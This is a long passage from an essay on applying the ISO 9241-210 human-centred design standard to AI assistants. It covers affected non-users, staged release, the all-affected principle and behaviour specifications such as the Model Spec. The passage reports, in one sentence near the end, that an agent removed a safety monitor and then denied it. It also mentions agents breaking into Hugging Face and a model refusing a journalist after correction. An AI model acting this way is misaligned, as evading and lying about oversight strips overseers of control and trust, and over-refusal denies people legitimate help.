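Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, many of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Most companies reserved wide discretion over serious steps such as pausing development, with phrases like "may consider". They also left unclear who had the final decision or a veto. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit.

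The low scores call for some caution because the reviewers work or worked at SaferAI, an organisation that campaigns for stricter risk management, and they marked written commitments, which companies may exceed or fall short of in practice. Companies have also revised their frameworks since the review. But the finding about vetoes doesn't depend on the weighting of the criteria. A person who wants to influence a release needs to know whom to persuade, and most of the frameworks do not make that clear.

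The review groups its governance criteria under decision-making, advice and challenge, audit, board oversight, risk culture and transparency. None of these headings concerns users or other affected people, so the review leaves open whether any framework gives them a formal role. OpenAI's 2025 framework provides for advice from subject-matter experts inside and outside the company, and the White House deadlines provide for auditors and board members. Neither reserves a role for affected people, such as the nurse who relies on the assistant or the teacher who marks essays it wrote.

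Affected people may be left out well before the final sign-off. Companies decide during planning which stakeholders to engage and how much risk to accept (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*). A group left out at that stage has to argue later against criteria it had no chance to shape.

Frameworks are easier to change than the standard, and some have legal weight. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it, although Stelling and colleagues note that nobody yet knows what would count as a violation. If a lab promised in its framework to consult affected people before certain releases, a regulator might be able to enforce that promise, but a company that foresaw this might decide not to make one.

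### When a company can correct its mistakes

Repeating the design cycle makes a release safer only if the company can correct a bad version before it does serious harm. A rough formula shows what this depends on:

harm before correction = r × N × (d + c)

Here r is the number of serious harms per user per day, N is the number of users, d is the number of days the company takes to notice the problem, and c is the number of days it then takes to correct it. Suppose an assistant seriously harms one user in a million each day, and the company takes ten days to notice the fault and four to fix it. About 16,800 people would be harmed if the assistant had 1.2 billion users, compared with 14 if it had a million.

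This is the argument for staged release, but having fewer users also makes the harm harder to notice. If a thousand people try the same assistant for two weeks, the chance that any of them suffers the harm is only about one in seventy. The company could finish its preview without seeing a single case and then expose everyone else to the risk.

Repetition works best with a hosted feature. If the assistant's new function for explaining medical letters sometimes misreads a dose, the company can switch it off for everyone at once, correct it and try again. The correction doesn't help patients who have already taken the wrong dose, so the company still needs a fast way to hear from them. Being able to switch the function off quickly helps little with effects that appear only after months of use.

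OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in stages, with a preview for selected organisations through the programming interface and Codex, its coding tool. OpenAI wanted to test whether legitimate users could still complete normal work despite the new safeguards, and these organisations were well placed to help it find out. The preview excluded ordinary ChatGPT users, so it could provide little evidence about people such as a lonely teenager or a patient with a question about medicines.

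Once a company publishes a model's weights, it can no longer correct or withdraw the copies people have downloaded. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and published its weights on 4 November, according to Sebastian Raschka (2026) in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*. During those twelve days, Moonshot could still have decided to keep the weights private. Now it can publish a better version, but it cannot make anybody delete the old one. OpenAI acknowledges that attackers can retrain its open models to get around their refusals, and that it cannot add protections or revoke access after publication.

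Any safeguard must therefore be in the weights before publication. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Removing knowledge is a sensible choice because restoring it is harder for a downloader than switching off a refusal. But the previous model had scored 33%, so even after the removal Moonshot released a model with far more hacking ability than the last one, and it cannot recall the weights.

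The permanence of published weights also has benefits. Researchers can examine the weights, and people who depend on a version can keep it after the company stops supporting it. A user group might well support publication for these reasons. The group would need to be involved before the upload, because the decision can't be reversed afterwards.

OpenAI can cut off access to Astra but cannot reverse a successful attack on a hospital or a power grid. Even a single attack might be unacceptable, so average harm per user is not a very useful measure. Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude that when a decision is irreversible, meaningful control exists only if someone can prevent or limit it beforehand. The same reasoning applies to a reversible release with irreversible effects.

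Withholding such a model also has drawbacks. Defenders can't use it to find and repair flaws, and a competitor may publish something similar in the meantime. These are good reasons to give defenders early access, as OpenAI planned with Astra, but much weaker reasons to give everyone the same functions. A company has to gather more of its evidence and do more of its consultation before release when it can correct less afterwards.

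### Learning from the public

OpenAI has long defended iterative deployment, the practice of releasing successive models, watching how people use them and adjusting. The first argument for it is that no evaluation can cover every product, attack and working routine, as OpenAI argued when it previewed GPT-5.6, and that feedback from real users shows where safeguards get in the way. Supporters add that people and institutions adapt better to a series of modest changes than to one enormous one, and that withholding a model denies people its benefits. The first argument resembles the case ISO 9241-210 makes for repeating the design cycle.

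Critics object that this turns the public into test subjects. In a medical trial, participants agree to take part after hearing about the risks, an independent committee reviews the plan, and the investigators decide in advance what result would make them stop. A person who accepts the terms of a chat service has none of these protections. The company also earns money for as long as it runs the experiment.

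Defenders of iterative deployment can rightly answer that many faults appear when a product is in mass use, and that longer laboratory testing would only postpone their discovery. That doesn't justify finding them with a billion people, because a company can first recruit volunteers who know what it is testing. The GPT-5.6 preview came fairly close to this because its participants were selected partners. The plan for Astra was less careful in this respect. OpenAI expected the safeguards at launch to cause "more friction than we ultimately intend" and meant to adjust them afterwards, so ordinary users would lose some work while the company found the right settings.

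Another answer, which holds only for some people, is that users can stop using the assistant. An employee whose firm has chosen it may have little choice, and leaving after a serious harm is too late to prevent it. The teacher who marks essays written with the assistant doesn't have this option because she never signed up for it.

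## Users, stakeholders and people affected without using the system

ISO 9241-210 divides the people around a product into users and other stakeholders. A user is a person who interacts with the system, including the ticket machine's technician and the inspector. A stakeholder is an individual or organisation with a right, share, claim or interest in the system, or in its having characteristics that meet their needs and expectations. Clause 5.2 recommends that designers consider users and other stakeholders, including anyone whom the product's use can affect "directly or indirectly".

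An affected non-user is someone who does not use a system but whose interests are affected by its use. The standard has no separate term for such people and treats them as a kind of stakeholder. According to a note in the Bureau of Indian Standards text, the standard uses "human-centred" instead of "user-centred" to emphasise effects on stakeholders beyond the people usually considered users. In practice, according to the note, people often treat the two terms as synonyms.

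The standard's requirements are narrower than the term "human-centred" suggests. Clause 7.2.2 requires a developer to identify the relevant stakeholder groups and their goals and constraints, but the measurable criteria and evaluation that follow concern users. A company could therefore list teachers in its description of the context of use, note that they want to know who wrote an essay, and do nothing more about them.

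The standard also recommends that developers identify the needs of other stakeholders, and it suggests showing them prototypes for feedback. According to a note to clause 7.3.4, settling a conflict between requirements can mean involving them. But the standard has no measure of success for people who don't use the product. The share of users who complete a task, for example, doesn't cover a teacher who only receives essays, because the teacher has no task to complete with the assistant.

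### Five people at the boundary

A doctor who types a patient's symptoms into a chatbot and chooses a dose with its help is a user. If the doctor prints the chatbot's explanation for the patient, the patient becomes a user too, because they make use of the output. A patient who only takes the pills is better described as a stakeholder whom the use affects directly. Patients could help decide what doctors should tell them about the chatbot. A trial could follow what happens to the patients as well as whether the doctors found the answers useful.

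Whether a job applicant counts as a user depends on how the employer sets up the screening. An applicant who answers a chatbot's interview questions is a user, while one who emails a CV that a recruiter then feeds to the same model is only a stakeholder, even if the model rejects both for the same bad reason. Being a user is of limited help because ISO defines usability for specified goals, and a developer that sells to employers might specify a quick interview. The applicant could finish quickly and still lose the job because of the model's error. Involvement would be worth more if applicants helped choose the criteria for judging the system, such as how often it may reject qualified people, and tried out the procedure for challenging a rejection.

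Suppose somebody asks an assistant about a local builder and the answer includes an invented fraud conviction. The builder has never used the system and may never learn why customers stopped calling, but has an interest in it and perhaps a legal claim, and is therefore a stakeholder. Nobody can predict whom the assistant will describe falsely, but the developer can identify the group at risk, which is everyone a user might ask about. The developer could ask volunteers to check answers about themselves, consult people whom earlier versions misdescribed, and accept corrections from people without an account.

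The illustrator loses commissions because clients now generate their own pictures. Clause 5.2 covers her because the product's use affects her indirectly. The company could object that every successful product takes business from somebody and that competitors are not a "relevant" group. The standard does not define "relevant". Her claim is stronger if the company trained the model on her drawings. If she also uses the assistant to write invoices, a user test would record her opinion of the invoices but not her lost commissions. She would probably want to negotiate about training data, payment or whether the company should offer image generation at all, but the standard's process has no stage for that.

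When somebody uses a model to attack a hospital, the attacker is the user. Helping every user achieve their goals would make the attack easier, so a design team has to leave the attacker's goals out of the specification and work against them. Patients whose operations the hospital cancels are stakeholders, but no company can identify them before the attack and invite them to a workshop. Hospital security staff and people who lived through an earlier attack could take part instead. Clause 5.2 fits less well when an attack has no user. OpenAI was still training and evaluating the agents that broke into Hugging Face, which is hard to call use of a product. Hugging Face would still count as a stakeholder under the general definition.

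All five people are at least stakeholders, but almost everyone has some interest in what a widely used assistant does and so counts as one. Who is selected therefore depends on which groups the developer considers relevant.

### Objections to starting with users

Sasha Costanza-Chock's book *Design Justice* (2020) criticises user-centred design for serving people who already have access to technology. Designers study existing users, or the customers they hope to win, and improve the product for them. They leave out people who lack the money, internet connection or language to use the product, so it continues to suit those people badly. Supporters of design justice want the communities that bear the burdens of a design to lead the work.

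This is a serious problem for an AI assistant. Conversation logs are the easiest evidence for a company to collect, but they contain little about people who gave up after one try because the assistant handled their language badly. ISO 9241-210 partly addresses this by recommending design for people with the widest range of capabilities, and it gives the example of extending a product to elderly people. But the recommendation applies to "intended user populations", and the company decides whom it intends to serve. Wider access would also do little for the builder or the illustrator, whose problems don't come from a lack of access to the assistant.

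Don Norman, co-founder of the usability consultancy Nielsen Norman Group, raised a different objection in *Human-Centered Design Considered Harmful* (2005), an essay for the magazine Interactions. He warned that designing around particular people or groups could improve a product for them but make it worse for others. A design that suits users today may also stop suiting them as they gain skill. He argued that cars, kitchen tools and violins work for people all over the world, without systematic user studies, because their makers understood the activity, meaning a coordinated set of tasks such as cooking or communicating. He recommended designing for activities. He also doubted that invented user profiles, such as a 37-year-old single mother studying for an MBA at night, had ever helped anyone with a task like laying out a control panel.

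Ted Han argued in a 2005 mailing-list reply, *Human-Centered Design 99% bad*, that Norman's complaints described poor execution and gave no compelling reason to abandon human-centred design. Norman wrote in a clarification, *HCD harmful?*, that he had not changed what he advocated. Han's reply holds fairly well for ISO 9241-210, which lists invented user profiles among the possible outputs of a project but also requires developers to describe goals and tasks.

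Norman's approach of studying the whole activity makes a design team less likely to overlook affected non-users. In hiring, for example, applicants are part of the activity whether or not they touch the software. The approach is harder to apply to a general-purpose assistant, which people use for thousands of activities. Norman also thought that a product sometimes needs a "design dictator" who ignores what users say, and such a person could ignore everyone else just as freely. His example of the car, which drivers everywhere learned to operate, is less reassuring for pedestrians, who had to adapt to it even if they never drove.

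### When everyone affected means nearly everyone

Political theorists have long discussed a more generous rule, the all-affected principle, under which everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace it to a maxim in Justinian's legal code, "What touches all similarly must be approved by all". The modern debate began with governments, but many contributors to the volume Fung and Gray introduce extend the principle to companies and charities. Influence can range from a vote to a requirement that decision makers review the effects on the people concerned.

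One case in that volume resembles the problem of affected non-users. The Gates Foundation supported AIDS treatment in Botswana with about $100 million, and deaths from AIDS fell significantly. Over the same period, infant mortality rose and maternal mortality rose sharply. Some critics blame the higher pay in AIDS work, which they argue drew doctors and nurses away from primary care. If they are right, a survey of the programme's patients would have shown a success, because it would not have included the mothers who were harmed.

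In 2007 the philosopher Robert Goodin argued that the all-affected principle, taken seriously, includes almost everybody. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* (Lagerspetz, 2015) sets out and criticises his argument. Suppose a company can afford to build either an image generator, which would take work from illustrators, or a live translation service, which would take work from interpreters. If only people whom the final decision actually affects may take part, the illustrators have a say only if the company chooses images, and the interpreters only if it chooses translation. Nobody could know who was entitled to take part until the company had decided.

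It is sensible to include both groups, because the decision could affect either. For the same reason, if the company could spend the money on a hundred other projects, the people those projects would help or harm could also claim a say. Goodin accepted this conclusion and wrote that, in principle, almost every person alive should have a vote on "virtually everything virtually everywhere". He thought this impractical and suggested looking for arrangements that came as close as possible.

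Lagerspetz replies that people wanted the principle to help them decide where to draw boundaries, but on Goodin's reading the ideal has no boundaries. The principle therefore cannot show which of the workable boundaries is best. He adds that including too many people can be as harmful as including too few. If a decision affects a thousand people and a million others also vote on it, the thousand lose control of their own affairs. Goodin answered that people with nothing at stake would vote at random, so their votes would cancel out. Lagerspetz finds this unrealistic, because people also vote from prejudice, mistaken beliefs and trivial interests.

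An AI company would face this problem if it polled its users about an image generator. Illustrators would be a tiny minority of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion users, and the others would not vote at random. Many would mildly favour free pictures, and they could easily outvote the illustrators, whose livelihoods would be at stake.

### Size, probability and subjection to rules

One way to narrow the principle is to give people a say in proportion to how much a decision affects them, as Angell and Huseby (2020) advocate in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*. In their example, three people each care immensely about one proposal and have a small stake in defeating the other two. With equal votes, all three proposals fail by two to one. With votes weighted by stake, all three pass, and each person gets the result that matters most to them. The illustrators would do better under such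 a rule, but somebody would have to measure the stakes, and people would have a reason to exaggerate theirs.

A threshold is simpler to apply. Mark Warren, a contributor to Fung and Gray's volume, gives particular weight to interests in self-development and self-determination. Losing a livelihood would plausibly meet that threshold, while annoyance at the assistant's tone would not. Goodin, in *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, later emphasised the frequency, range, depth and certainty of people's interactions. Frequency would favour the assistant's daily users, but Goodin adds that a single dealing with a cancer specialist can matter more than many routine contacts. By the same reasoning, the builder's one false conviction can matter more than many routine uses of the assistant.

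Probability could also limit who counts as affected. *Constituting the polity, constituting the demos* (Owen, 2012) defends a version of the all affected interests principle restricted to people whom a decision actually affects, and argues that being affected entitles a person to a justification rather than to membership of the body that governs. Before a release, a company can only estimate who those people will be. A cut-off based on probability alone would exclude hospital patients, because an attack on any one hospital is unlikely, but include users who are almost certain to suffer a slight inconvenience. It makes more sense to consider probability together with severity, and to do so for whole groups, because the chance that some patients will suffer from an attack is much higher than the chance that any particular patient will.

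Other theorists ask whether people are subject to rules, rather than whether they are affected. Under the all-subjected principle, people who have to obey an authority should have a say in its decisions. Olympe de Gouges used this idea during the French Revolution to argue that women who could go to the scaffold should also be able to enter the legislature. The principle suits states better than AI companies. A company's terms of use bind its users but not the builder, the illustrator or the hospital's patients, so applying the principle to a company would bring back the standard's preference for users.

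People affected by a decision do not always have a claim to influence it. In an example from ANU's *Thesis Proposal Review*, Sherlock bets £500 that Mary will accept John's marriage proposal. Her answer affects him, but he has no right to influence it. An investor who has bet on an AI company's share price is in much the same position when the company decides whether to release a model.

Having a say also isn't always enough. Anna Stilz, another contributor to Fung and Gray's volume, points out that a minority may lack the votes to defend its vital interests. Some protections therefore have to apply whoever takes part in the decision. The builder, for example, shouldn't have to win an argument with other stakeholders to avoid being called a fraud.

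None of these limits produces an exact list of participants. The most practical one for a company is modest. Fung and Gray call it a "democratic tripwire", meaning that somebody should investigate if a decision harms people's important interests and they have no influence over it. A developer could record in its context-of-use description how badly the product could harm each group, how likely that harm is and what influence the group already has. Outsiders who saw these entries could then dispute the company's view of which groups are relevant.

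### Samples, advocates and delegates

No company can talk to a billion users individually, let alone to everyone else. For consumer products, clause 5.3 accepts "appropriate representatives" in place of users. The standard uses the term loosely, to cover both samples and advocates. A note to clause 5.6 explains "representative" as corresponding to the target population of end users, while clause 5.7 mentions people who can represent a group's perspective. The group doesn't have to agree to the choice of representatives in either case.

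The people in a statistical sample resemble the wider population but have no authority to speak for it. Sampling suits questions such as how many people notice a warning. It can easily miss small groups. If one user in a thousand belongs to a certain group, more than a third of random samples of 1,000 users will include nobody from that group. A sample of users also excludes non-users by design.

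An advocate, such as a patients' charity, argues for a group's interests and often knows more about the subject than a randomly chosen member. Future victims of an attack can have only advocates, because they do not yet know they will be victims. But a group does not choose its advocate and cannot dismiss them, so a company could pick whichever charity already agrees with it.

An elected delegate has authority from the group, reports back to it and can lose the position. A trade union could send a delegate for employees who have to use the assistant, and an illustrators' association could send one for its members. People about whom the assistant makes false statements have no such organisation and usually don't know one another. Lagerspetz counts representation as participation only when the people represented can authorise their representative. Other arrangements may lead to better decisions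 without giving the group a part in making them. If a company tested its assistant with a well-chosen sample of people and announced that the public had taken part in the release decision, it would be treating research subjects as delegates.

Most people affected by AI projects have had little involvement in them. Stoyanovich, Lewis and colleagues (2025), in *We Are AI*, conclude from earlier research that developers tend to consult stakeholders marginally and seldom give them power to decide. The reasons include tight release dates and the difficulty of fitting lay opinions into technical work. Few projects that set out to include stakeholders treat community advocates or support staff as full participants. Van der Maden, Lomas and Hekkert (2024), in *Developing and evaluating a design method for positive artificial intelligence*, add that the technology develops unpredictably and that the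 parties communicate poorly and often lack the relevant expertise.

Training can reduce the gap in expertise. Stoyanovich and colleagues designed a course of five 90-minute sessions for people without a technical background. In a group of 15 librarians and other university staff, average self-rated understanding rose from 4.08 to 6.33 out of 10, and in a later group of 26 it rose from 4.19 to 5.89. The participants volunteered and rated their own progress, and librarians are unusually well prepared for such a course, so other groups might gain less. Still, seven and a half hours is short compared with the time it takes to develop a frontier model. Some contributions need no course; the builder, for example, already knows that the conviction is false.

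## Requirements for a system whose behaviour cannot be fully specified

The builder's complaint is easy to turn into a requirement that hardly anyone would dispute: the assistant must not invent criminal convictions. Meeting it is harder because there is no faulty line of code to correct. The company can train the model further or filter questions about private people, but it still won't know whether the next answer about the builder will be true.

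A team that writes requirements can face two kinds of uncertainty. Uncertainty about needs is not yet knowing what people want from the system or how they will respond to a design. Uncertainty about behaviour is not knowing what the finished system will do in a given situation. Repeating the design cycle, as clause 5.5 of ISO 9241-210 recommends, mostly reduces uncertainty about needs. This is how the railway's team learned that visitors wanted to buy tickets by destination. Uncertainty about behaviour was not a concern for the team, because the same buttons would always produce the same ticket.

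The developer of a trained model has seen only a tiny part of what it can do. The same question can also get different answers, because the program usually picks each word partly at random, and an update can change answers that nobody meant to change. Zhao and Xu (2025) point out in *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* that errors in conventional software are often predictable and traceable, while those of AI systems can emerge unpredictably when the system is given new data.

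In 2020, before chat assistants became popular, Qian Yang and colleagues examined why designers who coped well with other complex technology had trouble with AI. Their paper, *Re-examining Whether, Why, and How Human-AI Interaction Is Uniquely Difficult to Design*, attributes the difficulty to uncertainty about what an AI system can do and to the complexity of its output. A designer can plan a screen for each of a spam filter's two possible results, but not for everything that an assistant might produce when it writes text, code and medical advice. Since then, developers have begun to publish descriptions of how their models should behave, and researchers have let outsiders draft such rules and try them out.

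### Why repeating the cycle may not be enough

The case for repeating the design cycle rests on four assumptions that hardly need stating for a ticket machine:

1. The faults that matter will show up when people try the design.
2. A design that works in a test will work the same way next time.
3. The team can correct one fault without causing others that it fails to notice.
4. The version that people tested is much the same as the version that the company releases.

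If all four hold, each round removes some faults and keeps what earlier rounds got right.

Faults in an assistant can stay hidden because any trial covers so little of its use. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the company's models do not fully match the Model Spec, its public description of how they should behave, partly because real use includes many unusual cases that appear only at scale and no training process can cover them all. More rounds of testing help only if they reach those cases, and a team can't recruit participants for a situation it hasn't thought of.

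A single successful test is also weak evidence that a requirement is met. If an assistant gives the wrong dose in one answer out of fifty, a team that asks the question once has a 98% chance of seeing a correct answer and marking the requirement as met.

Corrections can have side effects too. OpenAI warns that a model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations. Suppose the company trains its assistant to stop accusing private people of crimes. The assistant might then avoid the whole subject and refuse to help a journalist check a court record. The team would discover this only by repeating tests that the old version had already passed.

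When the company replaces the model, much of what the team learned about the old model's answers becomes doubtful. What the team learned about people's needs still holds, so it can build on this knowledge from round to round. For example, visitors to a town still don't know the fare zones, and patients still want to understand their letters.

Conventional software has always had this problem, though to a lesser degree. Large programs contain undiscovered faults, and repairing them can break other things. But a programmer can usually trace a fault to its cause and work out what else depends on it, while a team correcting a trained model has to rely much more on tests.

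Repeating the cycle does improve models, but a team can't assume that each round preserves the gains of the last. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) measured how often OpenAI's models complied with the Model Spec and found 72% for GPT-4o and 87% for the much newer GPT-5.4 Thinking. Part of the rise is due to changes in the Spec after the older models were trained. The earlier GPT-5 Thinking scored higher than GPT-5.4 Thinking, at 89%.

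### The standard's documents applied to an assistant

The description of the context of use has to cover user groups, their goals and the tasks they perform. For a general-purpose assistant, a description that covers everybody rules nothing out, so it doesn't help designers. A list of the most common uses could miss rare ones that do serious harm. A workable compromise is for the company to study closely the activities where a mistake would be serious, such as asking about medicines, and to mark the rest as unstudied. Whoever decides on the release can then see how much of the likely use the company has not looked at.

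The assistant also lacks information about its context. A railway company knows where its ticket machine stands, but an assistant, as OpenAI acknowledges, has only what is observable in the current interaction. That rarely includes the user's full situation, their purpose or the safeguards around them, so the assistant can't tell whether a nurse or a person in danger is asking about overdoses. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's October 2026 revision of the Model Spec added guidance on using past chats and memories. These may help with regular users but not with first-time users, and they could mislead the assistant if the nurse's teenage son borrows her account.

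Measurable criteria run into a different difficulty. Diverting a call to voice mail, the task in the standard's own example, has a definite end, and the caller can find out whether it worked. Somebody who asks an assistant about a medicine may go away satisfied with a wrong answer. Success depends both on how often the assistant is right and on how well people handle what it tells them. Suppose that 95% of its answers are correct, that 90% of people understand a correct answer, and that 60% of people recognise a wrong one. Then:

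- people who leave with the right information: 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5%
- people who accept a wrong answer: 0.05 × 0.40 = 2%

This assistant would meet a criterion that 85% of users succeed, but that criterion does not cover the 2%, which a doctor would probably ask about first. The specification needs a separate limit for them. The team also has to repeat the measurements over time, because an update can change the assistant's accuracy, and people who have grown used to correct answers may check fewer of them.

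Prototypes also lose some of their value. A team can use a cardboard ticket machine to test whether people can reach the buttons, and sketches of an assistant's screens to test whether people notice a warning. But testing the assistant's behaviour requires the model itself, and a test with an unfinished or older model is weak evidence about the one the company will release. Even with the right model, a participant in a laboratory starts with no history, whereas a customer of two years may have stored memories that affect the answers.

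OpenAI has tried to narrow the gap between testing and real use through the Model Spec. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that, under the October version, the model should treat the side effects of its actions as real even when a task looks like a simulation or an evaluation. Tests would resemble real use more closely if models reliably followed that instruction, but a developer would need evidence from outside the tests to know whether models follow it.

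### Written descriptions of intended behaviour

A behaviour specification is a developer's written account of how it wants a model to behave. OpenAI published the first version of its Model Spec in 2024. It contains a small set of hard rules that users and businesses cannot override, a larger set of defaults that they can change, and an order of priority for conflicting instructions. Short examples show how to apply the principles. In one, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, and the Spec requires the model to supply it without first demanding an ethical justification. A public health charity might well object to that, and because OpenAI has published the example, the charity can cite the specific behaviour it objects to.

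This is the closest thing AI developers have to the standard's specification of user requirements. It is better for outsiders in one respect, because it is published, and ISO 9241-210 does not require a company to publish anything. OpenAI wants people to be able to tell whether a behaviour is "a bug or a feature". The builder could cite the default on truthfulness to argue that the false conviction is a bug.

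The two documents differ in what they cover. The Model Spec describes the model and leaves out much of the surrounding product, such as monitoring and the enforcement of usage rules. It has extra principles for users under 18, but it is not organised around user groups and their circumstances. OpenAI's employees write it, and a broad set of "cross-functional stakeholders" from departments such as research, legal and communications approves the final changes. These stakeholders do not include teachers or illustrators, although OpenAI also collects comments from the public.

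In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It dropped most of the rules on style. OpenAI wrote in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need good judgment for situations that their instructions "don't explicitly address". The company thus accepts that it can't list every situation in advance, and tries to describe how the model should reason in those it hasn't listed.

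Anthropic's behaviour specification, *Claude's Constitution* (2026), distinguishes two ways of guiding a model, by setting clear rules or by cultivating judgment and values. Anthropic generally prefers cultivating judgment because it adapts to new situations, but concedes that this makes behaviour less predictable and harder to evaluate. It considers rules most useful when errors would be severe, when the model's judgment may not be robust enough, or when a lack of firm commitments would invite manipulation.

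The choice between rules and judgment matters a great deal to a team that has to write measurable criteria. Testers can check the rule "Do not state that a private person has a criminal record without a source", but it covers only one kind of falsehood. "Act with care" applies to every conversation, but two testers could disagree about whether an answer satisfies it. Under Anthropic's conditions, the team could sensibly use rules for the builder's case and for medicine doses, and judgment for the conversation with somebody who cannot sleep.

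A specification depends more on its examples when it relies on judgment. OpenAI wrote in March 2026 that its examples usually involve a hard request close to an important boundary. Mowshowitz found that many of the new examples in October had obvious answers, so they gave the model and readers little guidance on difficult cases. People who know a subject well could supply better ones. A pharmacist, for instance, could describe a request that looks like misuse but isn't.

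A specification also describes the behaviour a developer is aiming for. OpenAI's is usually up to three months ahead of what its models do, so the text does not show how a model behaves today. The gap between intended and actual behaviour can be serious. According to Constantin, OpenAI disclosed a week before the October revision that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

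Guo and Wolfe tried to measure this gap. They divided the Spec into 225 points and wrote 596 short test conversations with the help of AI models. A model answers each one, and GPT-5 Thinking grades the answer five times on a scale from 1 to 7. A median of 6 or 7 counts as compliant. Each conversation comes with a note on what compliance would mean in that case, so a team can count how often a model complies with even a vague value.

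The results rest on fewer than three conversations per point on average, too few to establish how reliably a model follows any particular point. The conversations are also simple and do not try to trick the model. Guo and Wolfe advise against taking the overall percentages too seriously, because they don't reflect how often a situation occurs or how much it matters. The model that did the grading also received the highest score, which is another reason for caution. Above all, the percentages measure whether a model behaves as OpenAI intended, and a user might still find a fully compliant answer useless.

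### Letting experts try out their own rules

In *PolicyPad*, Feng, Kuo and colleagues (2026) applied methods from interface design to the rules for a chatbot's answers. They first observed 19 workshops that OpenAI and outside researchers held between January and April 2024. Nine American mental health specialists sorted examples of what users write to a chatbot and drafted rules for the answers. The specialists had no model that followed their rules, so they couldn't see the rules' effects. One of them worried that a rule that seemed good "may have an unanticipated consequence you don't realize".

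The researchers then built PolicyPad, a shared editor connected to a language model. A group reads sample conversations, writes rules and has the model answer the same conversations again under the new rules. Members can continue a conversation to look for weaknesses. They can also rewrite an answer by hand, after which another model suggests a rule that would produce a similar answer. A round takes minutes, so the experts can soon find out whether a rule expresses what they meant.

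In the evaluation, ten mental health experts and twelve legal experts worked in eight groups. Each group spent 25 minutes drafting rules with PolicyPad and 25 minutes with a simpler tool, which had the same editor and model but no built-in conversations or checklist of aims. The researchers varied the order. With PolicyPad, the groups wrote 40 rules that the researchers judged new compared with OpenAI's Model Spec, Anthropic's 2023 constitution and an earlier set of legal principles. These made up 51.9% of the rules written with PolicyPad. With the simpler tool, the groups wrote 10 new rules, or 18.2% of the total for that tool.

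Although the rules written with PolicyPad were judged more novel, experts from other groups rated the two sets about equally for importance and agreement. The judgement of novelty was uncertain because an AI model made the first selection, and the two researchers who checked it agreed only moderately before they discussed their differences. Unlike the simpler tool, PolicyPad suggested rules, and the groups accepted every suggestion, so some of the additional novelty may have come from the software.

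The rules are perhaps the most useful result. One group of lawyers wanted the model to answer "what can I do" questions and leave "what should I do" questions to a lawyer. Another wanted it to find out where the user lives before giving a full answer, because laws vary by place. Mental health experts wanted it to ask how long a problem had lasted and how distressing it was. Rules like these move part of the context-of-use description into the conversation, because the design team can't know each user's circumstances and the model has to ask. No clients or patients took part, so it is unknown whether people in distress would put up with the questions.

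PolicyPad reduces uncertainty about needs, at least as professionals see them, and reveals some unexpected behaviour. It can't show how a released assistant will behave. Each session started with five sample conversations per task and used Llama 3.3, which received the rules as standing instructions. A company that trained the same rules into a different model could get different results. Feng and colleagues recommend holding such sessions after basic training and before the later stages that use the rules, when the company has not yet committed much work to them. Nearly all the participants worked in the United States, so their rules may not suit other legal and health systems.

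### Limits on bad outcomes and narrower releases

A requirement can limit how often a particular bad outcome occurs instead of prescribing the right answer for every situation. In the builder's case, it might allow an invented crime in no more than one in a million answers to questions about named private people. The company has to define the outcome and the kind of question that counts, and measure again after each update.

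A fixed rate becomes less protective as use grows. If people ask 20 million such questions a day, one in a million still means 20 false accusations daily. The company could set a ceiling on the total instead:

permitted rate = acceptable number of cases per day ÷ number of such questions per day

A ceiling of two cases a day would permit a rate of one in ten million at this volume. Confirming such a low rate before release takes an enormous number of trials. Averages can also hide a group that suffers far more than its share, such as people with the same name as a convicted criminal.

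The builder would want the number to be zero, but no company can promise that for a trained model. A company can more easily commit to what it does afterwards, such as blocking a false claim within two days of a complaint. He might value that more than a lower rate he cannot check.

A company can also release a system only in contexts that it has studied. For example, a hospital might offer patients an assistant that only explains discharge letters. The design team could watch patients read their letters, test the assistant on real ones and set criteria for that task. The team would then have the specified users, goals and surroundings that ISO's definition of usability assumes. It would also have a smaller range of behaviour to test, although the assistant's answers would still vary.

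A narrow release would leave patients elsewhere without help, and many would paste their letters into a general chatbot that nobody had studied for the purpose. The groups that are hardest to study, such as speakers of minority languages, might also have to wait longest. Restriction works best for functions that a company can separate from ordinary conversation. The company can withhold access to bank accounts or medical records until it has studied how people use that access, but it can't easily stop people from asking about their health. For functions with severe consequences, starting with a narrow release and widening it gradually seems the best available way to keep human-centred requirements meaningful.

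### ISO's own work on intelligent systems

The subcommittee responsible for ISO 9241-210 examined this kind of technology before chat assistants spread, in ISO's 2020 technical report 9241-810 on robots, autonomous vehicles, software agents and other intelligent systems. The report concludes that ergonomics will have to do more, cooperate with new disciplines and perhaps adopt new tools and methods. An annex sets out changes that existing ergonomics standards would need, but the report leaves solutions to future standards. ISO nevertheless confirmed the 2019 edition of ISO 9241-210 in 2025 without revising it.

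Guidance on AI is to come in a separate document, ISO 9241-812. DIN dates the start of the project to February 2024 and lists it under ISO's working group on human-centred design processes. The voting and comment period on the committee draft closed on 31 August 2025, which is the latest stage that Albania's standards directorate records. After that stage, the committee must reach consensus before the text becomes a draft International Standard, and ISO's members then vote on it twice (ISO, 2026).

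According to its scope, the draft will provide practical guidelines for ergonomists and interface designers, based on the technology's current maturity. These may help a team decide how an assistant should ask for missing information or indicate uncertainty. The scope excludes philosophical, ethical and political issues. The 2020 report also left those to other standards, but it identified where ethical issues arise and covered effects on society and government. The draft's scope no longer lists such effects, so the guidelines are unlikely to help a company decide how much weight to give an illustrator's lost commissions.

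## Testing with users before release and monitoring afterwards

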